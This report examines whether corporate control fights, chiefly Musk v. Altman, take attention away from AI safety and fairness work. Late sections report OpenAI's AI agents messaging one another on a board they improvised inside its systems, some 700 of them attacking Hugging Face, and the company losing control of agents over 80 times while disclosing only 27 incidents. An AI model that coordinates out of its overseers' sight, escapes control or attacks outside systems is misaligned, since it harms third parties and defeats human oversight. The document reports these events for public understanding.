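# Whether corporate control disputes divert attention from AI safety and fairness work

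## The disputes, the work at stake and what diversion means

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and since 2023 their founders, directors, investors and rivals have fought over who should run the companies and who should profit from them. The longest fight concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two of its 2015 co-founders: Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Elon Musk, who left its board in 2018 and now runs a competitor, xAI. Over the same years, researchers and campaigners have complained that AI companies do too little to make their systems safe or fair to people.

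Some critics argue that fights over ownership and money use up attention, funds and people that would otherwise have gone into safety and fairness work. Others think the lawsuits expose safety failures that would have stayed hidden. A third view is that commercial competition causes both the fights and the neglect of safety and fairness, so ending the fights would not end the neglect. Choosing between these views requires evidence about budgets, staff and news coverage, as well as clear definitions of "dispute" and "diversion".

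### The disputes so far

A control dispute is a fight over who owns, governs or directs an AI company, whether in court, on its board or through a takeover bid. OpenAI has been through all three.

The first dispute was between OpenAI's board and Altman. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a commercial arm that answered to the nonprofit's board. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman had his job back, under a largely new board.

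Musk sued in California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June and sued again in federal court in August. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of taking donations for a charity and then turning it into a business that enriched them. In February 2025, while the suit was pending, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.375 billion for control of OpenAI, and the board refused within the week. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

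Musk v. Altman, the clearest example of a control dispute in the industry, reached a jury in Oakland in late April 2026. Axios reported in *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* that Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, change OpenAI's structure and award damages that his side put in the hundreds of billions of dollars. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces IPO Challenges Even After Court Victory Over Musk* (2026), the suit had threatened OpenAI's restructuring and its plan to sell shares to the public.

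On 18 May 2026, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026), so they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman did what Musk accused them of. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but no established outlet appears to have reported that he filed.

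Two other suits involving OpenAI concern trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had obtained secrets through engineers it recruited, as reported in Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), and xAI has appealed. Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July 2026. OpenAI has asked for time to consider counterclaims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

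A monetisation dispute is a fight over how an AI company earns money or who receives it, and may involve advertising, revenue shares or a share sale. One example is a different Musk lawsuit, easily confused with Apple's. In 2025 his companies sued Apple and OpenAI, arguing that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut rival chatbots out of a very large market. The dispute was over access to paying customers, not control of OpenAI. It has partly ended in a private settlement between Apple and Musk's company, and the judge refused to show OpenAI the terms (AppleInsider, *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI*, 2026).

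Real cases mix claims about money with claims about control. In Musk v. Altman, OpenAI (2026) complained to the court that Musk had at first named a single remedy, the surrender of more than $100 billion, which the OpenAI nonprofit would pay to him. Just before trial, it said, he switched to asking that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that Altman be removed from the board. This account comes from a filing meant to defeat Musk, but it shows the same lawsuit moving from a claim mostly about money to one mostly about control. Anyone who counts disputes by type will therefore have to make some arbitrary calls.

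### Safety work and fairness work

In this report, safety work means research, testing and policy that aim to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Fairness work means research, auditing and policy that aim to stop them from treating groups of people unjustly or distributing benefits and harms inequitably.

One engineer's account includes examples of both safety and fairness work. Devin Kim worked at xAI from April 2024 until the company fired him in September 2025, and he is now suing it. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers filed to open the case, describes safety work that Kim says he proposed in July 2025: testing xAI's chatbot, Grok, more strictly for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and training it to refuse dangerous questions. It also describes fairness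 work, a study he began in June 2025 with xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, of Grok's political bias and whether it treated racial groups differently. Kim says he found that Grok did treat them differently, and that he sent a written report to the legal department. All of this is one side's allegation, but such tasks are ordinary at an AI company.

Kim calls both projects "AI safety", and the same small team handled both. Safety and fairness research have separate literatures and often separate advocates, but inside a company they can share a budget and a manager, in which case a cut affects both. Elsewhere they compete, and a dispute that draws attention to the risk of human extinction might help safety work but not fairness work, so an estimate for one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

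### What would count as diversion

Diversion is a fall in safety or fairness work, or in attention to it, that would not have happened without the dispute. Put as a subtraction:

D = W₀ − W₁

W₁ is the work people did, and W₀ is the work they would have done without the dispute, usually called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe W₀, so anyone who claims or denies diversion has to estimate it.

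Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers when a lawsuit begins and 30 when it ends. The diversion, D, is the number it would have had at the end without the lawsuit, minus 30. If the company would have grown the team to 60 had its executives not been preparing for trial, D is 30. If managers had already decided to move 20 researchers onto products regardless of the lawsuit, D is zero. If they would have cut the team to 20 and held back only because opposing lawyers were examining the company's safety record, D is minus 10, and the lawsuit protected ten jobs. All three cases have the same headcounts, so a before-and-after comparison can't show the size or direction of the effect.

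This is why neglect of safety during a dispute does not prove diversion, as xAI illustrates. Kim says that he was protesting about a lack of resources and attention for safety from December 2024 onward. Musk was suing OpenAI throughout that period and bid for it in the middle. The timing is consistent with diversion, but Kim blames his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, who, Kim says, called AI safety "useless" and wanted to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. If Kim is right about Ba, xAI would have neglected safety about as much without any lawsuit against OpenAI, and W₀ is close to W₁.

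It is unclear whether the lawsuit distracted Musk from safety testing. According to Kim, Musk wanted proper testing and had to step in around August 2025, when Ba tried to avoid tests that European rules required. Musk might have stepped in sooner without the lawsuit, but Kim does not claim this, and Musk was also busy with Tesla, SpaceX and, for part of 2025, a government post. Blaming the lawsuit for the neglect would require some evidence that it, rather than his other commitments, kept him away.

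"Without the dispute" also needs a definition. If only Musk's lawsuit and his bid were removed, he would still own a company that competes with OpenAI for customers, chips and engineers. Removing the rivalry as well would change the whole industry. The critics' claim is about the disputes, so the fair comparison removes only those and keeps the companies, the investors and the competition as they were. A broader comparison would count any damage done by competition itself as damage done by the lawsuits.

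Whether a dispute diverts work also depends on the period measured. If a company postpones a safety test by three months because the engineers who would run it are gathering documents for lawyers, less safety work gets done that quarter, but the total for the year may be unchanged. The delay still matters if the company released the model before running the test.

A record that someone cancelled a planned test and gave the litigation as the reason would be strong evidence, better than timing alone. Comparing companies would provide weaker evidence, but still better than timing. If safety teams shrank at companies in a control dispute and held steady at similar companies outside one, the dispute would be a more likely cause. Clean comparisons will be scarce because there are so few companies at the frontier and several are suing one another.

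### Attention, money and people

A dispute could divert public and political attention, organisations' time and money, or staff. These behave differently enough that evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

The attention in question is mostly that of people outside the companies, such as journalists, legislators and voters. When a newspaper fills its front page with a trial between two billionaires, it has no room there for a study of biased hiring software. But a famous trial can also increase the total attention paid to AI. It can draw in people who would otherwise have read nothing about AI that week, and some of them will go on to read about its dangers. Coverage of a dispute can also inform people about safety if the subject comes up in court, though in Musk v. Altman the judge ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside the scope of the trial.

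Legal fees divert money from whatever the company would otherwise have spent it on, which might be computing power. Time is a tighter constraint than money. A company can hire more lawyers, but it has one chief executive and perhaps a few dozen people who understand how its safety tests work, and any hour they spend preparing testimony is lost to their other work. Advocacy groups and universities have much smaller budgets than the companies, so a modest legal bill could displace a larger share of their work.

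When a safety researcher resigns over a boardroom fight, the company loses that person's work, but the field may not. Reuters, in *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026), reported that the engineer, Kim, now heads a think tank focused on AI safety. The field kept a safety researcher whom xAI lost, but people outside a company usually can't test or retrain its unreleased models, so the two jobs are not equivalent. Any figure for lost staff should therefore specify whether the loss is to one company or to the field.

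### Two lawsuits about safety itself

Not every lawsuit against an AI company is about who controls it. In two cases from 2026, the parties are fighting about safety itself, and these cases do not fit the definitions neatly.

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They accuse the companies of unfair business practices under California law and of creating a public nuisance (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The orders they seek include a ban on the companies developing or deploying any system more capable than their best as of the filing date, and a ban on AI systems conducting or directing, on their own, research aimed at more capable AI (Hetzscholdt,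 *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, 2026). The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported that no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

This suit is not a control dispute, although a court order of that kind would take decisions out of the companies' hands. The plaintiffs want to limit what the companies may do, whoever runs them. They seek no shares or board seats and do not care who is chief executive. If limiting what companies may do counted as a fight for control, so would every safety regulation, and the critics' complaint about corporate infighting would also apply to remedies that many of them favour.

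The subtraction still applies to this case, but the results are odd. The plaintiffs' effort is itself safety work, since they are trying to prevent serious harm through policy. Inside the defendant companies, however, the case could reduce safety work. If it reaches discovery, the stage at which each side can compel documents and testimony, the people with the most to hand over will include those who test models for danger. If the plaintiffs won, the companies would have no new frontier models to examine and might do less safety testing than before. D would then be positive even if the public were safer, because D measures work, which is only a stand-in for safety.

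The nonprofits also told the court that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms the companies' models threaten, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The claim probably has a legal purpose. California lets private parties sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. In 2023, in a case the California Medical Association brought against the insurer Aetna, the state's supreme court held that an organisation can qualify by spending resources to counter the practice it objects to, though spending on the lawsuit itself does not count. The nonprofits' claim may still be true, but they attribute the diversion to the technology, not to a dispute over ownership.

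Florida's suit against OpenAI may have prompted safety work rather than diverted attention from it, but the order of events can't establish that. In September 2026 the state asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reported that a spokesperson afterwards said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. OpenAI could equally have been reacting to its own models' break-ins at other organisations that summer.

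Kim filed the other case on 9 June 2026 in Santa Clara County, claiming that xAI fired him in retaliation for his warnings, days before he was due to present his findings on Grok to the company's leaders. He also says in his complaint that most of the safety team left xAI after his dismissal. He seeks damages and argues that the company fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting. The case is an employment claim centred on a safety dispute, not a contest over who owns xAI or how it makes money.

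xAI fired Kim in September 2025 and he sued nine months later, so the lawsuit cannot have caused the loss of his work. If anything caused it, on his account, it was the earlier argument with Ba. That argument was about what the company should do, but calling it a control dispute for that reason would make the critics' claim true by definition. Whenever people inside a company argue over whether to do safety work and the side in favour loses, less safety work gets done.

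## The case that the disputes take attention away from safety and fairness

Shortly before Musk v. Altman went to trial in April 2026, Mother Jones' *The Girls Are Fighting, AI Edition* argued that while the two men squabbled over corporate structure, OpenAI had openly given up responsibility for safety.

The article compares OpenAI's conduct with its early promises. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-minded project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at their work. By 2026, the article says, OpenAI had energy-hungry data centres, a deal with the Pentagon and a chatbot involved in several mass shootings. It had also published 13 pages of proposals for safety nets to help society cope with more capable AI, which the article interprets as a company leaving everyone else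 to clean up after it. The article concludes that neither Musk nor Altman seemed to be listening to the people the technology is meant to help.

The Mother Jones article links the quarrel to the neglect with the word "while", without directly claiming that one caused the other. Its evidence on safety is thin, since a company can propose social safety nets and still test its models properly. The magazine also discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Still, it is easy to build a causal argument from the article. The effects of OpenAI's products matter more to most people than whether the company is legally a charity, and people who spend the spring hearing about its charity status may hear less about its products.

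### Who makes the complaint

Writers worried about concentrated power make this case most bluntly. The New Republic's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Are on the Same Side*, published after the verdict, called the feud a "relatively minor plot point" in a longer story of AI companies imposing their plans on the public with government help. It focused instead on data centres, jobs and political spending. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft together spent $47.1 million on lobbying in Washington in 2025, and a pro-AI campaign fund that Greg Brockman helped to launch had raised more than $75 million for the midterm elections. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026), responding to a New Yorker profile of Altman, similarly argued that his rise or fall is not the story that matters, because the industry will demand scale and speed whoever leads it.

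Levy (2026), in *As the Musk v. Altman trial wraps up*, reported a similar complaint from a labour campaigner outside the courthouse. Simone Harper of One Fair Wage, which was campaigning for a $30 minimum wage, said there was "no reason that this should get so much attention from the media" when her campaign got none. A minimum wage campaign is not AI fairness work, so even if Harper is right, the loss she describes is not the kind of diversion this report examines. Her group had also gone to the trial because it attracted reporters, and a local radio station covered the campaign as a result.

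Others outside the court objected to the industry itself. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), protesters against both men came regularly, with signs saying the real losers were ordinary people whose lives the industry was upending. An anonymous essay, Oakland Review of Books' *The billionaires’ duel at the courthouse* (2026), objected that the court was asking people to leave their jobs and serve on the jury for roughly $8 an hour, less than they earned at work, to settle a contest between two billionaires.

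People concerned with safety tend to say that the trial drew attention to the wrong issue. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in Fortune (2026) on the day of the verdict that the trial had "asked the wrong question". He argued that Musk and Altman were each offering to keep AI safe through personal stewardship, so the trial became a search for "the right billionaire". In his view, it obscured the fact that a handful of companies now write the real rules of AI in their internal safety policies. He wants those companies to set the policies through a documented process with expert input, hold senior officers accountable when a model crosses a danger threshold, and report audit results to an independent board committee. Courts would then check whether directors had taken the process seriously.

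The columnist Allison Morrow, who regards AGI as little more than science fiction, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite premise. In *A subplot of the Musk-Altman trial*, she argued that if the executives believe their own warnings, someone ought to ask how society should control the technology, and that the trial offered only a choice among a few companies and billionaires.

Anthony Aguirre is more concerned with the risk of human extinction. He runs the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs. In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), he doubted that love of humanity was driving any of the parties and said, "It's power." He was criticising their motives and did not say that the trial had taken anything away from safety work.

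The closest complaint from people focused on discrimination is about Altman's public statements, not his lawsuits. Sarah Myers West, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has said that people like Altman push accountability into the future. She would rather discuss racially biased facial recognition, faulty predictive policing and misinformation. A long argument about what Altman promised Musk in 2015 doesn't help someone with those priorities either.

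These critics disagree about whether the lawsuit was irrelevant to safety and fairness. The New Republic and Jacobin argue that it hardly matters who controls OpenAI, because any owner would behave in much the same way. Many people who fear catastrophe think it matters a lot. Nathan Calvin, the top lawyer at Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit, told Fortune (2025) that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the safety panel on OpenAI's restructured board, provided the panel could hire staff. Calvin sees corporate structure as partly a safety question, so in his view some of the attention to the lawsuit was attention to safety.

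Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) show in *Views on AI aren't binary* that researchers fit poorly into the stereotype of an "Ethics" camp that cares about present social harms and an "Alignment" camp that cares about extinction. People on both sides think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, worry about competitive pressure, and support many of the same regulations. They differ more over how likely AI is to escape human control, which affects how they would spend a limited budget. Both groups could resent the news coverage of a billionaires' lawsuit, but they would disagree about what the news should have covered instead.

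### The argument in premises

The critics rarely spell out the steps. Put together, their complaint runs as follows:

1. Attention is limited.
2. Disputes over control and money absorb much of the attention that people give to AI.
3. Some of that attention would otherwise have gone to safety or fairness.
4. When safety and fairness get less attention, people do less work on them.

If all four are true, the disputes reduce safety and fairness work. Each premise needs its own evidence.

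Any one person or institution has limited attention, and a legislature has only so many days for hearings. But a famous trial can also raise total attention to AI, so testing whether a dispute displaced other AI topics requires figures for all AI coverage during the dispute. If total coverage rose by as much as the dispute coverage, the dispute may not have displaced any other AI topic.

Showing that disputes take up much of the attention requires counting stories, searches or hearing time and calculating the disputes' share. Impressions are easier to find, such as the public broadcaster KQED's introduction to a podcast on the trial, which said that "all eyes" had been on the courtroom for three weeks. But three weeks is a small part of a year, and KQED was not a neutral judge because it was promoting its own programme. Most of the smaller disputes, such as the trade secret cases, would add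 little to the count.

The claim that the attention would otherwise have gone to safety or fairness is the hardest to support, because it is about stories that were never written. Suppose a newspaper normally runs 100 stories about AI in three weeks, 20 of them on safety or fairness. During a trial it runs 130, of which 60 cover the trial. That leaves 70 other stories, so the trial displaced 30. If it displaced every kind of story in proportion, the paper lost six on safety or fairness. If it displaced mostly gossip about other technology executives, the paper lost almost none. Even in the first case, six trial stories that dealt seriously with safety would make up for the loss.

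A useful test would compare the same reporters' output on days when the court sat and days when it did not. It would also help to know what editors had planned before they sent people to Oakland. Reporters might plausibly have covered the other litigation against OpenAI instead. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* notes that the company was defending dozens of suits at the time of the verdict, including consumer protection claims and one for wrongful death. California Insider carried a lawyer's view that the verdict was a diversion from a coming wave of AI cases. Lawsuits about what chatbots do to their users are much closer to safety than a lawsuit about an alleged betrayal in 2018, but it is a guess that reporters would have covered them.

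The argument also depends on public attention influencing safety and fairness work. Mother Jones reports an example that supports this link. After a backlash from users over the Pentagon deal, Altman said the company would amend the agreement to rule out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Public pressure changed what the company promised, which suggests that less pressure would have produced less change. But the backlash came in the weeks before the trial, when the feud was already prominent, so the episode also counts against the claim that such disputes divert attention.

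The link is probably strongest for legislation and corporate promises, which respond to voters and customers. It should be weaker for technical research. An engineer can test whether a model will help build a weapon without press coverage, although the engineer's manager may find funding more easily when the public is watching. Evidence for this premise would have to show that budgets, hiring or legislation rose and fell with coverage.

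### The better-known claim about extinction

A similar argument, current since at least 2023, is that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts people from the harms AI causes now. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) asked in September whether executives' calls for safety served as cover for them, and called the remedies proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "relatively toothless".

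Both arguments assume that attention is limited. Extinction and discrimination are both risks of AI, and advocates for each may seek money from the same funders and time from the same regulators. A lawsuit over ownership competes with both causes for attention, so someone can blame the lawsuits for diverting it without taking a side between safety and fairness.

Critics also say that talk of extinction benefits the companies because it makes their products sound powerful and places the danger in the future. That argument is harder to make about a trial in which witnesses called Altman dishonest and potential jurors insulted Musk. However, a trial's effects are easier to separate from those of everything else that happened after ChatGPT appeared, because a trial has dates and talk of extinction has no clear beginning or end.

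In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most careful treatment of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They reconstruct the argument from opinion pieces, blog posts and interviews as two premises. The first is that talking about extinction has four effects, and the second is that if those effects occur, the talk distracts from real harms today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is sound if both are true. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

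| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes: funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT's success explains it more simply | Not shown; the money could support work on both present and future harms |
| Technology executives dominate policy debate and argue for self-regulation | Partly: they are prominent, but academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the best-known warning | Unlikely; they already had power and money, like tobacco and energy executives before them | It could, but firms in every industry resist regulation |
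| AI companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence: Google's chief executive publicly condemned biased output from its image generator | Doubtful; whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using staff agreements to stop warnings reaching regulators | To some extent, if the talk is abstract and plays down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Mostly not: California's governor signed bills on deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud | The evidence points the other way; the governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk | In principle |

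The authors conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless for preventing it. But the authors doubt that attention to one risk always reduces attention to others, because a warning about a very large risk can lead people to ask about smaller ones too.

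The paper's case against distraction is weaker than its case against the causal claims. To show that present harms kept their share of attention, it cites an earlier analysis, from 2023, which found that searches for AI ethics and funding for ethics organisations had held steady or grown. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that interest in ethics would have grown faster without the talk of extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's survey experiments avoid the problem by comparing people who read about extinction with people who did not. The paper also answers critics of the focus on extinction risks, and one of its authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on those risks.

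### Putting the same questions to the disputes

The most obvious alleged effect of the disputes is that they take up news coverage. They evidently took up some during the trial, and cause is easier to establish here than it was for extinction talk, because without a lawsuit there would have been no trial to report. But interest in stories about these men does not depend on the lawsuit. In October, almost five months after the verdict, Aronoff (2026) made much the same complaint in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, prompted by a round of interviews Altman gave, company scandals and a film about him. She argued that it suits technology executives when people discuss their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies. Without the trial, other stories about Altman would probably have taken part of the space.

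It is less clear whether the coverage distracted people. The New Republic's own article cites an analysis in which cancellations of data centre projects reached a record in 2026, with local opposition stopping 20 projects worth nearly $42 billion. Local opponents apparently achieved this while the national press was still interested in Musk. More coverage might have helped them stop more projects, but the figures provide no evidence of that.

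Gadinis and Morrow describe a subtler effect, in which the disputes make a question about rules look like a question about personalities. This happened in the courtroom, where the lawyers had to argue about Altman's character because Musk was asking for his removal, and the judge had kept the wider dangers of AI out of the case. Outside the courtroom the effect is doubtful. A control dispute gave Gadinis both his audience and his main example. He published his proposals in a business magazine on the day of the verdict, when interest in the subject was high, and his best evidence that investors overpower charters was the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, likewise used the end of the trial to tell Axios that the real choice was whether AI would serve the public or lock people into products.

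Disputes can also affect safety work without diverting public attention. OpenAI served Calvin with a subpoena at his home while defending itself against Musk, and Encode is a small organisation with few people to spare for answering one. The lawsuit therefore affected Encode's work, but how much other work it displaced has not been established.

Personal hostility may also stop companies from cooperating. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reported Musk's proposal that the leading companies discuss safety every few weeks and give one another a week or two to examine new models before release. Musk acknowledged that this would require him and Altman to set aside their differences, and said he would do so if necessary. xAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others share information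 about threats and vulnerabilities. The feud may be one reason, though Quiroz-Gutierrez does not say so. But the feud cannot be the main obstacle to the reviews Musk wants, because the forum's members, most of whom are not suing each other, do not show one another their unreleased models either.

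## The case that the disputes help safety work

A dispute over control of an AI company might help safety work. It might reveal facts that the company would never have published, which regulators, journalists and outside researchers could then act on. It might also change who governs the company, and so who can hold back a model that isn't ready. Either effect would offset some of the diversion of attention from safety work, or even outweigh it.

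### What the witnesses said about safety

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific evidence about safety procedures in Musk v. Altman. OpenAI has an internal board that reviews new models before release. In a video deposition heard in court on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip that review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

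The next day the jury heard from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI, particularly the danger that a few companies would control most of the capability. Campbell said that during her years at OpenAI the company shifted its focus from research toward commercial products. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return in 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. She left at the end of 2024, when OpenAI closed her team, and told the jury it would be difficult to achieve the company's mission without work like her team's.

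Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that a lawyer cross-examining Campbell asked whether she understood how much computing power AI development takes. She agreed that commercial products need it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Altman disagreed when he testified the following week, saying that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). If he is right, the shift that Campbell described paid for safety research as well as products, though neither of them gave a figure.

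Natasha McCauley sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 until Altman's return as chief executive. In her deposition, she said that Altman resisted oversight and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. She had come to doubt that the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the commercial arm, and she expected the stakes for safety to rise.

Musk's lawyers then called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit governance, at a rate of $1,500 an hour. They asked him to assume that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model later proved safe. Because the question was hypothetical, his answer isn't evidence that Altman did these things.

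The broadest testimony came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour. *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he listed racial and gender discrimination, job losses, misinformation and psychosis in chatbot users among AI's risks. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would gain a large and growing lead over the rest, and that the resulting "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. This makes it harder to credit the lawsuit with improving safety, since Musk and OpenAI are both competing in that struggle.

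Musk, who had testified first, told his own lawyer that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. When OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk replied that a company seeking profit could not be safe (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*). He did not seem to recognise the term "safety card", an informal name for a developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, although xAI publishes such documents too. Musk had tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026), and Savitt also confronted him about having called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses".

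The jury learned more about Musk than about xAI from these exchanges. Kim's employment claim, which he filed the following month, contains much more detail about how xAI tested its chatbot and what it did not test.

Fairness barely came up. Apart from Russell's list, the main exchange came when Savitt suggested that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material, and Musk replied that reading such things doesn't make you racist or sexist. Axios noted that during Musk's testimony nobody had mentioned Grok's racist posts or the sexual images it had made of real people and of children. It suggested that OpenAI and Microsoft, which Musk was also suing, might be saving the subject for later or avoiding it because the law on chatbot behaviour is so unsettled. OpenAI was already defending lawsuits over what its own chatbot had told people, so neither it nor Grok's maker had much reason to explore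 the subject in court.

### What the judge kept out

Before the jurors came in, Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," and warned them not to get "sidetracked". Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, and a jury could decide them without settling how dangerous AI is. The judge also pointed out that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described. Musk still voiced some of his warnings. When his lawyer asked him to define AGI, he added that AI would be smarter than any human as soon as next year.

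The jury therefore heard safety evidence mostly when it was relevant to someone's character or to how the board worked. It heard about the disputed model review because the review bore on Altman's honesty, and whether the model was dangerous did not affect the claim. Because the verdict depended on timing, the jurors never had to say whether they believed Murati or agreed with Campbell about the company's priorities.

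A trial also examines past events. When Zico Kolter, a director of OpenAI's nonprofit who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified on 12 May, no lawyer in the courtroom could have known to ask him about a much more serious problem that was just beginning. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, has since set out the chronology. OpenAI researchers later disclosed that the company's AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, had been exchanging messages since that day on a board they had improvised inside its systems. In July about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

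### What came out only because of the lawsuit

Some of the most striking testimony had already been reported. Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, said that he told Murati the lawyers saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and that the company's top lawyer did not know where Altman had got that idea. Another lapse became public outside court in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it.

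The trial added sworn testimony to the Murati story. A witness who lies in a deposition risks prosecution, and the other side can question her, so her answer is stronger evidence than a book's account from people close to events. Officials can also use it more easily. But anyone who followed the company closely already knew the substance, so the trial should not get credit for uncovering it.

Kolter's testimony is more likely to be new. He said that his committee had formally asked OpenAI to delay a model twice, that its requests for more data had led to delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers, and Not For Private Gain had to take it from the trial transcript. The coalition also used that day's testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards. When a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit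 had staff working on AI safety research, he indicated that it did not and called it a "grantmaking organization".

Discovery also exposed a pattern of business between OpenAI and companies in which its own leaders hold stakes, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a page of criticism that appeared a year after the restructuring. The largest example is a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares. In response, a committee of the House of Representatives opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The officials' complaint is about self-dealing, though conflicts of interest could also distort decisions about safety. Nobody in authority appears to have acted on what Murati or Campbell said.

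State investigators have learned more about OpenAI's current safety problems than Musk's lawyers did. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the state's count, the company had told the public about only 27 of those incidents. The admission came out of an investigation into danger to the public and did not depend on a rival bidding for the company or suing its chief executive.

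Bonta's experience also shows the limits of an investigation. His office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public documents, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Musk's lawyers had a trial date and a judge to enforce their demands, and they got Altman, Brockman and Taylor to answer questions in open court.

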